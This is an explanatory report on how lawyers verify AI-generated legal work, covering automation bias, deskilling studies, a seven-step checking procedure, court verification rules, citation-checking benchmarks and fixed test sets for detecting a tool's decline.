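Reviewers need to know enough to recognise an error, and some researchers worry that regular use of AI weakens that knowledge. The most widely discussed evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In late 2021 they introduced AI that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy, but still did some colonoscopies without it. Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one *adenoma*, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

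The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers told The Hospitalist that a fall across several centres and most of the doctors pointed to a real change in behaviour. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, is more cautious. The patients in the two periods differed, and the researchers adjusted for several of those differences, but others may remain. The researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

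A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better, and two stayed about the same.

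Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore be a habit of looking less carefully that fades once doctors stop using AI. Even if so, lawyers who use AI every day could still look less carefully when they review a document without it, as the Polish doctors may have done.

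The only experimental evidence on skill in law suggests the opposite. The Minnesota researchers had predicted that students who used AI to summarise the rule would understand it less well and write worse memos once they lost the AI, but those students wrote better memos. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that AI had improved their summaries by 50% to 70%. The better summaries seem to explain the better memos, because the advantage disappears when the researchers control for summary quality. However, the students could look at those summaries while writing, so they still had some of the AI's help. They had also followed instructions to check the AI's summary against the sources, which a hurried associate might not do. The experiment lasted about three hours. Schwarcz still sees a risk to long-term skills and says there are no data on it.

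Lawyers' own reports conflict on whether AI is eroding their skills. Bloomberg Law, summarising its June 2026 survey of more than 700 lawyers, wrote that AI is "not eroding skills". IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* describes interviews with 16 senior leaders of commercial law firms. A behavioural consultancy concluded from these interviews that dependence on AI is impairing judgment, particularly among junior lawyers. Neither source tested anyone's skill. People are poor judges of a skill they seldom use without help, and senior lawyers were complaining about their juniors long before AI. For now, loss of skill is a plausible reason for missed errors, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for automation bias.

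### What a long good record does to attention

*Complacency* means paying less attention to a machine because it usually works. In the classic 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do several tasks in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about four-fifths. They also did much better when watching the system was their only job. A later review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributes both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). A law partner who reviews an AI memo between calls on other matters is dividing attention in much the same way.

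People also find it harder to spot things that seldom appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who expect to find nothing tend to stop looking sooner. Reviewing a contract is slower and more methodical than searching a picture, so the effect may be smaller in law. But if an AI tool makes a serious error in one document out of 100, a lawyer who reviews 20 documents a month and never misses an error will still find one only about every five months.

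Reviewers can reasonably relax somewhat once a tool has a good record. If a lawyer carefully checks 200 answers and finds no serious error, the tool's true rate of serious errors is probably below about 1.5%, provided that the answers are typical of its work. Checking the next answer as thoroughly as the first would waste time that could go to riskier work. But those 200 answers are evidence only about the version of the tool that wrote them, so a lawyer who doesn't know the tool has been updated will stay just as confident with much less reason.

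A tool can also seem to improve when it hasn't, because the lawyer using it counts only the errors they notice. Suppose a tool makes 20 errors a year in one lawyer's work. The lawyer catches 15 in the first year but, checking less carefully, only 10 in the second. The tool now seems to make a third fewer errors, which gives the lawyer a reason to check even less. If its error rate then doubles to 40 a year and the lawyer still catches half, they will notice 20 errors, only 5 more than in the first year, but the number they miss will have risen from 5 to 20.

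The mammogram experiment simulated such a drop on a small scale. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row, and then the system started getting 30% of its suggestions wrong. Many continued to follow it. Because all of them saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show whether they would have been more careful without that good start. No trial has yet tested whether, when a reliable tool gets worse, lawyers who have used it for months catch fewer errors than lawyers who are new to it. The expectation that they would is based on combined results from aviation, visual search and medicine.

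Some evidence from more realistic conditions is reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists used an AI system that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or about 2%. In only 12 of those 120 did a pathologist do worse by adopting the AI's mistake. If errors were always more dangerous when they are rare, we would expect more such cases. But the pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because some of them would probably have got those cases wrong without the AI.

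Sánchez also reviews a much larger Swedish trial of breast screening, with almost 106,000 women. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two human readers, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screenings, which would include many that the radiologists had missed, were no more common with AI support. Any complacency among these radiologists did not outweigh the benefit of a good tool. But the trial tested the tool only as it was, so it can't show how the radiologists would have coped if the tool had got worse.

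People may also become more careful once they meet errors. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they check AI citations by hand. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. Bad experiences may have taught the first group to check, or they may equally have found more fabricated citations because they already checked more. A single survey can't show which.

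If errors do make people more careful, how quickly lawyers respond to a drop in quality will depend on which errors increase. A rise in fabricated citations could make them more careful within days, because they would notice when they searched for a case and couldn't find it. But they would see little sign that the tool was overlooking more clauses or omitting more decisions, and could continue for months with the level of review that suited the better tool.

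## Checking one piece of work before it is used

A lawyer who follows a fixed checklist for every AI draft depends less on noticing that something looks wrong. The checklist also makes it harder to drift into lighter checking after months without an error.

### Seven steps for a brief or memo

Suppose a bakery left its shop before the lease ended, and the landlord is suing for the unpaid rent. The bakery's lawyer asks an AI tool for an argument and gets the paragraph below. The dispute and the cases are fictional.

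> A landlord who claims unpaid rent must first have tried to find a new tenant. *Harlow v. Pike* (2009). This duty is "immediate and absolute." *Castell v. Orme* (2016). It applies to shops as well as homes. *Dunn v. Avery* (2018). The landlord's agent, Ms Reyes, admitted that the landlord did nothing for seven months. Reyes deposition, p. 41.

The lawyer checks it in this order:

1. List every claim and the source given for it. The paragraph makes three claims about the law and one about the facts. Claims without a source go on the list too, because they are easy to overlook among claims that have one.
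2. Look up each authority in a primary database, meaning one that holds the decisions and statutes themselves, and compare the name, court and date. *Harlow* and *Castell* are there, but *Dunn* is not. The lawyer tries a second database before deleting it, since free collections have gaps.
3. Compare each quotation with the original, word for word. The court in *Castell* actually called the duty "immediate but not absolute".
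4. Read enough of each decision to see whether it supports the claim. *Harlow* was about an apartment. Without *Dunn*, nothing in the paragraph shows that the duty applies to a shop.
5. Check that each authority is still good law. A *citator*, a service that lists later decisions and marks those that overrule or limit a case, leads to a 2022 ruling. *Harlow* made the landlord prove that it had looked for a new tenant, but the tenant now has to prove that it didn't.
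6. Search for what the draft left out, without starting from the tool's answer. A textbook chapter on business leases mentions a 2020 appeal decision that lets business tenants sign away this protection. The bakery's lease contains such a clause.
7. Check every fact against the record. On page 41, Ms Reyes said that the landlord hadn't advertised the shop for seven months but had shown it to two people.

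A lawyer who stopped after the second step would have removed *Dunn* and filed the rest. The corrected brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* failed in a similar way, because it still misdescribed real cases.

In the fourth step, it helps to record each claim as supported, refuted or not found in the source, the three labels used in *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026). The third label matters because a reader who has to choose between yes and no may count a vaguely related passage as support.

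The most serious problem in the example turned up in the sixth step, which is also the hardest to do well because it means redoing work the tool was supposed to do. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a New York judge who considers it a major problem when AI-assisted filings ignore controlling decisions. The New York City Bar Association advises lawyers to add their own research to what the AI finds. Few lawyers can repeat all of the tool's research, so most have to choose what to check. The opponent's best argument is a good place to start, because the opponent will research it too.

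### Contracts and depositions

In a contract review, the main source is the contract, so the lawyer has few authorities to look up. The lawyer starts with the client's questions, such as which customers can leave after a change of ownership, rather than with the tool's list of findings. There are again three possible answers for each contract. It can support a statement, contradict it or not mention it, which are the categories used in ContractNLI, a research dataset that Demir describes.

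"Doesn't mention it" takes the most work to confirm. A search for "change of control" will miss a clause about "a transfer of most of the shares", so someone should read the most valuable contracts in full, even if the tool found nothing in them. Three other checks are specific to contracts:

- Look for later amendments, which do to a clause what an overruling decision does to a case. The tool may quote a clause perfectly although the parties replaced it two years ago.
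- Follow defined terms. A limit on liability of "twice the Fees" means little until the lawyer has read how the contract defines "Fees".
- Count the files. If the client sent 212 contracts and the tool read 209, the other three may be poor scans that nobody has reviewed.

A deposition is sworn testimony that a witness gives before trial, and its transcript often runs to hundreds of pages. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that helps lawyers check summaries of these transcripts. A model first extracts the key facts from the transcript, each with its page and line numbers. The program then marks each fact as fully present in the summary, partly present or missing, and checks whether the summary's references support its statements.

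Farzi and colleagues give the example of a summary that says a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited lines mention the $10 million but not life insurance. A lawyer who skimmed the lines for the number would find it and move on. The researchers therefore check separately whether a reference is accurate and whether it is sufficient.

The list of missing facts is useful because it gives the lawyer specific things to look for. But a model compiles the list, so the lawyer will get no warning about a fact the model overlooks. The paper demonstrates the prototype on nine transcripts, averaging about 3,760 lines, and does not test whether lawyers catch more errors with it. A lawyer can get some of the same protection by writing down the ten facts that matter most to the case before opening the summary, then searching the transcript for each. It also helps to read beyond the cited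 lines, since a witness may correct an answer 50 pages later.

The transcript may contain errors of its own. On December 4, 2026, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that state law doesn't require certified court reporters to prepare deposition transcripts, which allows for AI transcription, according to ABA Journal's *Texas Supreme Court clears way for AI deposition transcripts* (2026). If a case depends on a single answer, the lawyer should listen to the recording, if available.

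### What the rules require

Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal civil case certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to. The rule is older than generative AI and applies however the lawyer produced the filing.

Several US courts adopted or proposed more specific duties in 2026. Florida's took effect on June 15. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) and the accompanying rule change, anyone who signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The court also stopped lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements, which had differed from place to place.

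The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) proposes a broader duty. Anyone signing a filing would represent that they had verified its accuracy, including that its citations, quotations and holdings (what the cited courts decided) are not fabricated. In appeals, the duty would also cover references to the trial record. The court expected the change to take effect on October 1, but its list of orders (Supreme Court of Texas, 2026) shows no final approval up to September 22, and Demir still called it a proposal in October.

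Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's judges require filers to verify all citations, authorities and evidence produced by generative AI, and that those who don't could lose their case. In November, the 10th Circuit, a federal appeals court, made human review mandatory for all filings that use AI, according to Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026).

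Since late 2024, Ontario has required lawyers who file a written argument to certify that every authority listed in it is authentic. Checking this is easier in Canada than in the United States. Liu and colleagues quote an Ontario tribunal's remark that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", a free national database. US federal courts charge by the page for access to their records, and commercial databases can cost up to $100 per query.

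These duties all concern court filings. Rules of professional conduct cover the rest of a lawyer's work, including contracts and advice letters. *Duty of Competence & Generative AI* (2025), a law journal article, argues that these conduct rules will do more than Rule 11 or local court rules to regulate how lawyers use AI.

The main national guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in 2024. Williams quotes its central points. Lawyers should understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations", and how much they need to check depends on the tool and the task. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis" for relying on the tool's results.

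California's proposals became milder during 2026. The first draft would have required lawyers to verify any AI output they used in representing a client, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). After public comments, the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called instead for professional judgment about all aspects of AI use. The duty to verify would now cover the authorities a lawyer cites to a court, a client or anyone else. It would therefore apply to citations in an advice letter, which no opponent will check. The second comment period closed on August 6, and California had not adopted the changes by October.

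Omissions get much less attention. The ABA's model rules require lawyers to tell a court about a controlling decision that goes directly against their client if the other side hasn't mentioned it. This duty covers only decisions the lawyer knows of, so it doesn't apply when the lawyer is unaware of a decision because an AI tool missed it.

None of the texts from Florida, Texas or California requires anyone to monitor a tool's errors over time, or even to record which version they used. California's proposals would require managing lawyers to make reasonable efforts to set internal policies on AI, which could include monitoring. New York comes closest to requiring it. According to Williams, documents that guide the state's justice system include an instruction for legal aid programmes to track their own error rates. Williams objects that these organisations are poorly equipped to track them,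 and that the legal system generally asks for procedures, such as training and careful review, where it lacks evidence about how often the tools fail.

The ABA's allowance for earlier testing is particularly risky for tools that change, because a test in January provides no evidence about a model the vendor adopts in March.

### Software that checks citations

AI can do part of the checking. To measure how much, Liu and colleagues used 1,300 short passages. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were case descriptions that AI models wrote and the researchers checked by hand. The researchers kept 390 of the 1,300 passages for the final test.

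The checkers could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US decisions. The researchers ran five models in their own harness, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did best of the five. They also tested Claude Code with the newer model Opus 4.8. The table shows *recall*, the share of real errors a checker flagged, for each kind of error, and then *precision*, the share of its flags that were real errors.

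| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Misdescribed case | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% |
| Recall for all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 score | 55.0% | 68.8% |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum. For GPT-5, that is 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 ÷ (0.408 + 0.844), or 0.55. The score is convenient for ranking checkers, but a lawyer needs the separate figures. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 flagged 84 and missed 16. Those 84 correct flags made up 41% of all its flags, so it raised about 207 in total, of which about 120 were false alarms.

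In a careful lawyer's brief, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. The full dataset has about three sound citations for each bad one, so GPT-5 raised roughly 40 false alarms per 100 sound citations. At that rate, it would raise about 16 false alarms in a brief with 40 citations, one of them bad. Claude Code would raise two or three but would be more likely to miss the bad citation. These figures are rough because a checker can flag more than one part of the same citation.

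Some false alarms come from gaps in the free database. The test passages included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. Page numbers are often available only on Westlaw and Lexis, which helps explain the poor results on page-number errors. A checker with full access to one of those services should do better. Williams thinks existing products, such as Westlaw's Quick Check, already support citation checking adequately.

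The results could be worse for longer documents. GPT-5 was allowed 30 steps per passage and ran out of steps on about 30% of passages, although the typical passage had only two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations. But GPT-5 also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. One brief quoted the Supreme Court as writing "so theoretical and broad" where the court had written "so abstract and sweeping".

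GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models may well do better. But even a perfect score on this test would cover only the second, third and fourth steps in the list above. CourtListener doesn't show whether a decision is still good law, and the test doesn't cover missing authorities or misread facts. A lawyer can use such a checker to decide which citations to read first, but a clean report doesn't justify skipping the rest, because GPT-5 missed about one in six misdescribed cases.

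### When two models make the same mistake

A lawyer might ask a second model to check the first one's work. This helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. The correct answer to one question in Demir's test was "none of these", but all six text-writing models picked the same wrong description.

Requiring two models to agree reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, used alone, chose a wrong description on 18.4% of Demir's questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if Perplexity's pplx-decider gave the same one, the figure fell to 9.4%. But requiring agreement also sent 12.7% of the questions to a person for review even though the right description was on the list, compared with 3% for Gemini alone.

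Demir's results imply that pplx-decider alone chose a wrong description on about 26% of the questions. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 5% of the questions, about half the actual 9.4%, and they would choose the same wrong description on even fewer. Some of the overlap probably comes from questions that would be difficult for any model, and a lawyer can't rely on the second model for those.

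Models from different companies can share mistakes because they learned from much of the same text. Models from one company may share more mistakes, and the same unannounced update may affect them all. In the deposition prototype, one of Anthropic's models writes the summary and another checks it. Two products can also fail together if they search the same incomplete index. The worst case for a firm is a vendor that uses the same model to draft and to check, because one bad update could add errors and make the check less likely to catch them.

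Some checks don't need a model. A lookup shows whether a case is in a database, and ordinary software can compare a quotation with the original letter by letter. These checks keep working when the model gets worse, so firms should use them wherever they can and save human reading for what remains. But the lookup has to search the decisions themselves. According to Demir, a federal court dealt in October 2026 with filings whose author had taken statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

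### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the time this checking takes often makes the net gain from using AI negligible. Lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court, and AI tools produce statements without regard to whether they are true, so the more work a lawyer gives to AI, the more output the lawyer has to check by hand. In Yuvaraj's view, automated checkers do not solve the problem because they may have the same weaknesses, as LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* explains.

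Suppose a lawyer takes six hours to research and write a memo by hand. An AI tool could draft it in ten minutes, and the lawyer would then spend an hour editing it and another hour searching for omissions. If the draft has 20 citations and each takes eight minutes to check, the AI memo takes four hours and 50 minutes in total, which saves 70 minutes. With 30 citations, it takes ten minutes longer than writing by hand.

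*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply on the Canadian legal website Slaw, objects that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that editing a reasonable draft is faster than starting with a blank page. It adds that many litigators already cite cases they haven't read, so AI has exposed an old problem. It also criticises Yuvaraj for offering no measurements of how long lawyers spend checking, and for giving only a paragraph to lawyers who never go to court.

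A reader who commented on the reply defended Yuvaraj, arguing that cases found in a textbook or a citator at least exist, while someone searching for an invented case can lose a lot of time before concluding that it isn't there. The reader also argued that lawyers have to check for what the AI left out as well as what it wrote.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the lawyer would have done without AI. Reading all 20 cases after the draft adds little work for a lawyer who would otherwise have read them before it. It does add work for one who would have copied the citations from an old brief, but only because that method skipped a necessary check. Law students using GPT-4 worked much faster in the trials, which supports the view that AI saves time overall. But students in the later trial left false statements in their memos, so some of the time saved may have come from checking too little.

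A common compromise is to check more carefully when the stakes are higher. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) accepts Yuvaraj's argument for core legal work, where checking takes a lot of effort, but notes that checking low-stakes tasks takes little. For example, a lawyer can quickly discard bad suggestions for witness questions, but a brief that could decide a case needs all seven steps.

Opinion 512 also lets the amount of checking depend on the tool, which is riskier than basing it on the stakes of the filing, because a vendor's update may change the tool's reliability without changing the stakes. A firm that sets its checks by the stakes will still be doing them after an unannounced update.

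### What one document says about the tool

Even a perfect check of one document gives little evidence of whether the tool has got worse. Three errors in a memo with 30 citations are a weak sign of decline. If the tool normally gets 5% of citations wrong and the errors fall at random, about one in five such memos will have at least three errors by chance.

The lawyer also can't compare the result with earlier ones unless someone kept them. Most lawyers correct the errors without recording them, and the corrected memo looks the same whether the draft had one bad citation or six. The list from the first step already includes each claim, its source and the result of the check. If the firm also recorded the date and the name of the tool, a few hundred such lists could show a rise in errors that no single memo would reveal.

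## Measuring quality with a fixed set of test questions

The number of errors in everyday memos depends on the difficulty of the work as well as the quality of the tool. If a firm's lawyers spend March on routine leases and April on an unusual tax dispute, they will probably correct more drafts in April even if the tool hasn't changed. A *test set*, a fixed collection of tasks with agreed answers, avoids this problem by giving the tool the same work each time. The firm runs the set when it accepts a tool, to measure the baseline, then again on a schedule and after every update it hears about.

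### Choosing the tasks

A firm's closed matters are the best source of tasks because they reflect what its lawyers do and the firm already has a finished answer for each. *There is no free benchmark*, by Guha, Zhang and colleagues, gives two examples of how much the choice of questions matters. After Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in 33% of a Thomson Reuters tool's answers, the company replied that its own tests showed an error rate of 10%. Different questions may explain the gap, but Thomson Reuters did not publish enough about its tests for anyone to check. Another vendor, Paxton AI, advertised accuracy above 94% on a test that simple programs can answer almost perfectly by looking only at which words appear.

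Thomson Reuters (2025) advises firms to use test questions with the same mix of difficulty as their own research. If 20% of a firm's questions are simple, 60% are of medium difficulty and 20% are hard, the firm will learn little from a test made up mostly of simple ones.

However, an exact copy of that mix would contain too few of the rare tasks where mistakes can do the most damage. Guha and colleagues describe an AI model for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 overall but only 0.77 on patients without a chest drain, whose condition was still untreated and life-threatening. Vals AI (2025) found a similar weak spot in legal research tools, which scored 14 points lower on average when a question involved more than one jurisdiction. A firm that handles a few multi-state matters a year should therefore give them a larger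 share of the test questions than they have of its work, and report those results separately.

The best questions for revealing a decline are those the tool usually answers correctly, but with some difficulty. A question can't reveal a decline if the tool always gets it wrong, or if even a poor version of the tool would get it right. If the firm picks questions because the tool got them right in a trial, it should run them again to set the baseline. Some of those right answers were lucky, so the next score will usually be lower even if the tool hasn't changed.

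Before using a closed matter, the firm has to remove the client's name and change identifying details. This protects confidentiality and makes it harder for the model to recognise a dispute that ended in a published judgment. If the tool can search the firm's documents, the firm also has to block its access to the finished memo, because the tool could copy the answer from it.

Some test questions should ask for something that doesn't exist. A lawyer can ask for decisions that support a rule no court has accepted, or give the tool 30 contracts without a change-of-control clause and ask it to list such clauses. The contract question is easier to prepare, since a lawyer can read all 30 contracts but can't read every court decision. Each of these questions should be paired with a similar one that does have an answer, because a tool that always reported finding nothing would get full marks on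 the unanswerable questions alone.

### Keeping the set private and current

Once questions and answers are online, a model may learn them in training and do well from memory. The Australian law firm Allens (2025) tests AI models every year with the same 30 questions. It warns that its 2024 report, which included sample answers, may have affected the 2025 results, although it found no word-for-word copying. A firm that wants to reuse its test questions should store the agreed answers outside any AI product and check that the vendor doesn't train models on the firm's requests.

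The law also changes. A tool that correctly applies a new statute will lose marks if the agreed answer still follows the old one, so a lawyer has to review the answers before each run. The firm might replace a tenth of the questions every quarter and compare two runs only on the questions that appear in both. Some new questions should concern decisions from the last few weeks, because a set written in January can't reveal that a vendor's index stopped loading new decisions in March.

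A firm watching for a decline in its tool's quality can keep using questions that the tool answers well. Vals AI no longer runs new models on its *CaseLaw*, a private test about Canadian court decisions, because scores have levelled off, which makes sense for a company that wants to rank new models.

### Agreeing the answers and weighing errors

Two lawyers who know the field can each write an answer, then resolve any differences between the two. Williams notes that the right answer in law often depends on the jurisdiction, disputed doctrine and the client's strategy. The scoring guide should therefore list the points an answer must include, the mistakes it must not contain and any acceptable alternatives, instead of requiring a match with one model answer.

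Linklaters' *UK – The LinksAI English law benchmark* includes the scoring guide that the London law firm uses to compare AI models. Senior lawyers mark each answer out of ten, with five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity. This works for comparing models, but it is too lenient for a firm worried about harm to clients, because an answer with sound substance and clear writing could still get seven out of ten if all its citations were invented.

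A firm can give severe errors more weight. Suppose it deducts one point for an unclear sentence and ten for an invented case, a wrong deadline or a missed controlling decision. In the first run, the tool makes 20 minor errors and loses 20 points. In the second, it makes 10 minor errors and three severe ones and loses 40 points. Total errors have fallen from 20 to 13, but the tool has become more dangerous. Because a few severe errors can change a weighted score a lot, the firm should also look at each of them individually. *How law firms can truly know if AI works*, published in *Solicitors Journal*, recommends that firms set the accuracy they require according to the risk of each task.

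### Running the set more than once

If its contract allows this, the firm should run the set through the product its staff use, with the same settings and a new conversation for each question. Sending the questions directly to the underlying model would leave out the vendor's harness and retrieval. The firm should save every answer in full, with the date, the settings and any version the product displays.

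Spreading the questions over several days and several users' accounts also helps. The misrouting of Claude requests in August 2025 peaked for only an hour and affected some users much more than others, so a firm that ran its whole set from one account on one morning could have missed it.

Each question needs several attempts because a model can get it right once and wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question. All five scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, so their failures came mostly from inconsistency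 rather than inability. The gap could be larger or smaller in legal work, because the test uses questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and most of the mistakes involved pictures.

Repeating the test also shows whether a tool fails on the same questions each time or unpredictably. Suppose two tools each get 5% of answers wrong on a set of 100 questions. One always fails on the same five questions, while the other has a 5% chance of failing on each question every time it is asked. A single run would probably give them similar scores. Over five runs, the first tool still fails on only five questions, but the second fails at least once on about 23. Lawyers can learn to avoid the subjects on which the first tool fails, but they can't predict the second tool's errors.

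Repeating the questions, however, doesn't replace adding more. If a tool fails on the same five questions every time, the firm learns nothing more about the tool's average error rate after the first run.

### How many questions it takes

Chance affects every score, so a firm needs enough questions to tell a real decline from bad luck. A common standard is a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none (the *significance level*) and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of a chosen size (the *power*). If the two runs use different questions, each run needs approximately this many:

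n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ is the new one. 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², where 1.96 and 0.842 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. To detect a rise in errors from 5% to 10%, the firm needs 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 432 questions in each run. A slightly more exact formula gives 435. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 87% is a smaller change, so detecting it takes about 1,775 questions in each run.

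Reusing the same questions reduces these numbers, because the firm can compare the answers one by one. Only the questions whose result flips between right and wrong then matter:

n = 7.85 × f ÷ d²

In this formula, f is the share of questions that flip in either direction and d is the change in the overall error rate. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 87% because 5.5% of the questions go from right to wrong and 2.5% go from wrong to right. Then f is 8% and d is 3%, so the firm needs 7.85 × 0.08 ÷ 0.0009, or about 700 questions.

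| Change to detect | Different questions in each run | Same questions, 8% flip |
|---|---|---|
| Errors rise from 5% to 10% | 435 | 250 |
| Accuracy falls from 90% to 87% | 1,775 | 700 |

Some answers flip between right and wrong even when the tool hasn't changed. Before relying on these figures, a firm can find out how many flip by running the set twice in the same week. If 16% of answers flip instead of 8%, detecting the fall from 90% to 87% takes about 1,400 questions. Averaging several attempts at each question reduces this random variation.

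Marking the answers is the main burden. If a lawyer needs ten minutes per answer, marking 435 answers takes more than 70 hours and marking 1,775 takes nearly 300. A firm could mark fewer answers by using 100 different questions in each run, but the error rate would then have to rise from 5% to about 17% for the firm to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

A perfect score on a small set of questions doesn't rule out an error rate of several percent. By the *rule of three*, if a tool makes no errors on n questions, the upper limit on its true error rate is about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. After 60 questions without an error, that limit is 5%. A tool with a 5% error rate would answer 60 independent questions correctly about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

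Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At 5% significance, each comparison has about a 2.5% chance of showing a decline when quality hasn't changed, and the same chance of showing an improvement. A firm that makes 12 independent comparisons a year therefore has about a one-in-four chance of seeing at least one false decline. Running the set again before acting on an apparent decline would remove most of these false alarms.

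### When the marking changes instead of the tool

A firm might use an AI model to mark the answers, but that model can change too. Suppose the AI grader overlooks 20% of the tool's errors and wrongly marks 2% of sound answers as errors. If the tool's true error rate is 5%, the firm measures 5.9%. Then the tool's error rate doubles to 10%, and an update to the grader causes it to overlook half of the errors. The firm now measures 6.8%, an increase of only 0.9 percentage points.

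To guard against this, the firm can keep about 100 old answers that lawyers have marked by hand, and have the AI grader mark them again before each run. If the grader's marks differ from its earlier ones, the grader has changed. Williams points out that someone has to evaluate the AI grader too, and considers human judgment the most reliable method but the hardest to use on a large scale. Lawyers' standards can also shift over a year. Mixing some of the saved baseline answers with the new ones, with the dates removed, would show whether the lawyers have become stricter.

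Automatic citation checks have a different weakness, which is that they depend on how complete the reference database is. For *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), Ovcharov, who works for the legal AI company LEX AI, collected 400 answers from four AI models to 100 questions about Ukrainian law and checked the cited statutes against a database built from court decisions. With an early version of the database, 15% to 21% of the citations appeared to be invented, but the figure for the same answers was 0.1% to 1.1% with a much fuller version from ten weeks later.

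The fuller version was much closer to the truth. Ovcharov checked 54 citations that the early version had flagged in a fifth system's answers, and all 54 were real. Routine maintenance has since overwritten the early version, so nobody can repeat the original measurement. The four models also ranked in a different order under the two versions, but with only 100 questions, chance could explain every difference between the models.

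A growing database could hide a decline in a tool's quality. Suppose a tool's rate of invented citations rises from 1% to 3%, while the share of genuine citations missing from the database falls from 5% to 1%. The measured rate of invented citations falls from about 6% to about 4%, so the tool seems to have improved. A firm can avoid this by rechecking its saved baseline answers in the current database and comparing the rate for the new answers with that result.

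### Firms and groups that run such tests

Technology staff at large law firms often run tests like these, according to Above the Law (2025), but Linklaters is unusual in doing so openly. Its 50 questions cover ten areas of English law and call for a specialist with about two years' experience. The best model scored 4.4 out of ten in October 2023, and the best in the next round, OpenAI's o1, scored 6.4. Linklaters publishes its questions and answers, so future models may learn from them.

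Allens runs its Australian test alongside the Linklaters one and asks each question three times. It had 23 senior lawyers evaluate the 2025 answers. Top scores were inconsistent, and Allens reports that DeepSeek was the only model to get full marks on all three attempts at any question. The firm also tests several specialised legal products but left them out of its published results.

Both firms mainly use their question sets to compare general models from one year to the next. Neither describes rerunning a set to check whether a product its lawyers already use has gotten worse, and there appears to be no published example of a law firm doing so. Some firms may do it privately. Guha and colleagues argue that firms have a strong reason to keep their results secret, because knowing which tools work best gives them an advantage over competitors.

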